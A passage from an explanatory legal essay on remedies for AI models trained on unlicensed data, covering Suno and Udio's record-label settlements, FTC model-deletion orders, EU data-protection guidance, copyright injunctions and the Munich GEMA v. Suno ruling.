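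The announcement did not mention a ban on downloads or whether artists could refuse to take part. Electronic Groove reported that Universal's artists could opt in and would earn money both from training and from songs based on their work. Radio X cited a source close to the deal who said users could not export their songs for now.

Warner made its own agreement with Udio on 19 November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform*, and settled with Suno later that month. According to the Warner–Suno announcement, which Barchart carried, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then deprecate its current ones. Free-tier users would be able to play and share songs but not download them, while paying users would have a monthly download limit and could buy more downloads.

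Artists and songwriters would also have "full control over whether and how" their names, voices and compositions appeared in new AI-generated music, as quoted in Music In Africa's *Warner Music Group, Suno announce partnership and resolve litigation*. That promise covers the songs people generate, but it does not clearly let an artist keep a recording out of the training data.

### What changed in 2026

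In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), announced three new models on 9 September, developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. The chief product officer, Jack Brody, said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony, and would retire the older models the same day (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Udio had made less visible progress. That month, ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) described Udio's new service with Universal as still in development.

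| Company | Promise in late 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suno | New licensed models | Launched |
| Suno | Withdrawal of older models | Announced for the day v6 launched |
| Suno | No free downloads; monthly limits for paying users | In force |
| Suno | Artists control the use of their names, voices and compositions | Opt-in products still in development |
| Udio | Songs stay on the platform, with fingerprinting and filtering | Udio had also added copy protection to its streams |
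| Udio | New service trained on licensed music | Still in development |

Suno's changes are good evidence that a dispute over data can alter a product, but weaker evidence of what the new weights contain. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much of them, and that it has no structure in place yet for paying artists. Suno promised only to deprecate the older models, which does not require it to destroy their weights.

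The older models may still have some influence on v6. Suno generates two versions of each song, and it told Music Business Worldwide that the user data used to train v6 showed which version people preferred. If Suno gathered that data before September, people were choosing between songs generated by the older models. Under the presumption Mukherjee and Chang propose, the remaining plaintiffs could argue that v6 derives from those models. That argument would be weak because preference data probably contain very little of any recording.

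### Why Suno accepted these terms

The companies have not published their contracts, but their bargaining positions are fairly clear. Unlike the volunteers, Warner has a signed agreement with Suno, so it does not have to get around privity or prove that Suno accepted its terms.

Warner could also offer to drop its lawsuit. According to The Next Web, Sony is still suing Udio for $4.5 billion over 30,000 songs, the statutory maximum of $150,000 per song. Suno, which faces a similar suit, is valued at $5.4 billion. A company with that much at stake has reason to settle even if it thinks training is fair use.

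The size of Warner's catalogue also mattered, because one agreement with Warner removed a major plaintiff, while an agreement with a single songwriter would have removed almost none of the risk. Suno may not have needed the recordings themselves, since it built v6 without Universal or Sony and so could evidently do without even the largest collections.

Brody said the purpose of the partnerships was to build new products with the industry, not to acquire training data. Suno will need further permission for those products, such as the right to use a singer's voice. If Suno broke the download limits, Warner could presumably withhold that permission. The volunteers have nothing comparable to withhold from a company that has already downloaded all 10,000 files.

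These deals bind only the companies that signed them. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and in August 2026 they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno has admitted it obtained training audio from YouTube, but disputes the labels' standing to bring the claim.

The download limits also leave a gap, because a paying subscriber can still download and publish a song, and a stranger who trains a model on it has not agreed to the licence terms. Udio's walled garden, which keeps songs on its platform, is a better barrier. In July 2026 Udio added digital rights management, software that restricts copying, to its streams (Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026)). This makes copying harder even for people who have no contract with Udio. However, the law against bypassing such software protects copyrighted works,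 so it might not cover AI-generated songs in which nobody holds copyright.

### The FTC's deletion orders

In December 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete algorithms derived from wrongly obtained Facebook data. A later case concerned Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 Everalbum added a feature, on by default, that grouped photographs by face. According to the FTC, the company later told users it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, although most could not switch it off until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop facial recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses. It further alleged that the company had kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts.

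Everalbum's 2021 settlement required it to delete those photographs, the facial data of users who had not consented, and any facial recognition models developed with users' photographs or videos. This included models developed only partly with users' biometric information (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's acting chair, compared deleting models to making a company hand back money it had earned by deceiving customers. On her reasoning, quoted by Weil (2021), companies that use data unlawfully should have to give up the algorithms they built with that data.

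Two later settlements contained similar terms.

| Company | Main allegation | Models to delete | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about facial recognition and deletion | Any developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information | Ban on deceptive practices, section 5 of the FTC Act |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without parental consent | Any developed even partly with those data | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |
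| Rite Aid (2023) | Used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Any derived "in whole or in part" from the images | Ban on unfair practices, section 5 of the FTC Act |

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed its Kurbo weight-loss app to children as young as eight. WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department, and had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm under oath that they had done so. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete what it had built and, the FTC said, direct third parties to do the same, although the settlement did not bind those third parties.

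The phrase "in whole or in part" in the Rite Aid order (quoted in Mintz, 2024) is much broader than anything copyright offers the volunteers. Everalbum had to delete its models even though it had mixed its users' faces with other people's, and the FTC did not have to show that a model had memorised a particular face. If copyright worked the same way, the volunteers could demand the deletion of any model trained on one of their files.

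But the FTC was enforcing consumer protection rules, and private parties cannot sue under section 5. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete their models. The models were also fairly specialised, and a company would presumably fight much harder to keep a general-purpose model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

#### A retreat, and a deletion nobody ordered

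The FTC has since become less willing to demand deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014 in breach of its own privacy policy. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required deletion either. They quoted Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that people viewed deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available.

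The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells. The FTC then set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not concern training data, but the same review could extend to deletion orders.

In April 2026, Clarifai told the FTC that it had deleted three million OkCupid photographs, and told the office of a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them (Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026)). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Public pressure may therefore achieve what an order did not require, but in this case the deletion came 12 years after Clarifai received the data. The company did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

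#### The European approach

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, considered models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Regulators could respond with measures ranging from a fine or a temporary limit on processing to erasing the dataset or the model itself (Fox Rothschild, 2024). They must consider whether erasure would be proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead. They might also order retraining, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The opinion guides regulators and does not itself order any company to act.

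If a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data but then anonymises it, so that later use involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not make that later use unlawful, as A&O Shearman explains. This is closer to copyright's approach than to the FTC's. The lawfulness of later use depends on whether the model still contains the data, so a developer that prevents memorisation would improve its position under both data protection and copyright law.

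### Could a copyright court do the same?

US copyright law lets a court order the destruction or other reasonable disposal of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to make them, such as moulds, master tapes and film negatives. Lemley and Cooper think a court could presumably order the destruction of a model that contains a copy of a work. If a court found no copy inside the model but the model regularly produced infringing ones, the copyright owner could argue that it works like a master tape.

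A court probably can't use this power against a model that does neither, even if its developer infringed copyright by training it. The court could order the developer to destroy the training files, as the *Bartz* settlement also required, and leave the model intact. To reach the model, the volunteers would need a rule like the FTC's, which depends on how a company built the model and not on what the model contains.

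Even where a judge has the power to order a model deleted, they may be reluctant to use it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it throws away all the computing that went into training. Deletion adds little to a permanent injunction against using the model, except that it is irreversible. Under an injunction, the developer could store the weights and use them again if it later obtained a licence.

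#### When a judge will grant an injunction

Injunctions are not automatic either. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test American courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court required a claimant to show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money would not adequately compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
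4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Suppose the volunteers prove that the company's model has memorised 40 of their files. Withdrawing the model would affect all its users, most of whom have never seen an output based on those files. The company could not simply take the files out, because, as Lemley and Cooper stress, it is hard to make a model unlearn something. A judge might decide that the hardship to the company and the public outweighed the harm to the volunteers. A narrower injunction could require the company to filter the 40 files from its outputs.

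The judge could also let the company keep using the model in return for a continuing royalty. Mukherjee and Chang suggest this for cases in which a permanent injunction would be disproportionate. A royalty would be a fairly good substitute for a licence fee for Warner, but close to a defeat for the volunteers, because the company could ignore their conditions, keeping the weights private and selling the model to the police, as long as it paid.

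The *eBay* test may still suit the volunteers better than a record label in one respect. A label that licenses its catalogue to AI companies has shown it will accept money, and each new deal gives a judge another price to use. The volunteers have never sold a licence and can argue that no payment would replace the credit, contributors and shared improvements they have lost. The Federal Circuit recognised this kind of harm in *Jacobsen*, but Jacobsen was refused a preliminary injunction for lack of evidence. The volunteers would need records showing, for example, that contributions fell after the model's release.

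#### The Munich order against Suno

The Munich court's July 2026 judgment in *GEMA v. Suno* comes closest to a court-ordered withdrawal of a generative model. The court barred Suno from storing six songs in its models and from offering the model trained on them in Germany, according to Bristows. It also barred Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States. Each breach could cost Suno €250,000, PPC Land reported.

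German courts normally grant an injunction once a claimant has proved infringement and a risk that it will happen again, so GEMA did not have to pass anything like the *eBay* test. That helps to explain how a claim over six songs could keep a whole model off the German market. The judgment, which was not final, did not require Suno to destroy the model. Suno could comply by offering Germans a model that did not contain the songs.

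The Munich case concerned Suno's v3.5 and v4 models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Suno announced the retirement of its older models less than six weeks after the judgment, but eight months before the ruling it had already promised Warner that it would retire them. The judgment may have given Suno another reason to keep that promise, but it is unlikely to have been the main one.

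### What the volunteers could borrow

Warner got terms that copyright law does not provide, such as monthly download limits and a date for retiring models, because Suno wanted a settlement and a partnership. The FTC got models deleted without owning any of the data, but it chooses its own cases, and its priorities change with its leadership. The volunteers can sue for copyright infringement if they can find their expression in the model or its outputs. As in the software cases, they would most likely get money, an injunction or a settlement.

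The volunteers could improve their position by acting together. GEMA's members are also scattered authors, and few of them could afford to sue Suno alone. They entrust their rights to GEMA, which can prove who owns what, pay for the tests and negotiate a single agreement. In *GEMA v. Suno*, the court relied on German law governing such organisations when it accepted that GEMA was entitled to a judgment over copying in the United States (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026)). If the volunteers assigned their copyrights to one body, they would avoid the difficulty that defeated Hellwig in his case against VMware.

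Data protection law might do more for the volunteers' ban on surveillance. If the files include photographs of identifiable people in the EU, those people could complain to a regulator, which could in principle order the company to erase a facial recognition model trained on them. They would not have to show that the company had accepted a licence or copied anyone's creative expression. But the claim would belong to the people in the photographs, not to the volunteers who annotated them, and it could not force the company to share its model.

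In the United States, the volunteers would have to persuade the FTC to take up the case. Breaking their licence does not in itself deceive consumers, but if the company falsely advertised that it respected the licence of every dataset it used, the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive. Given the OkCupid settlement, the most likely result would be an order to stop making the claim.
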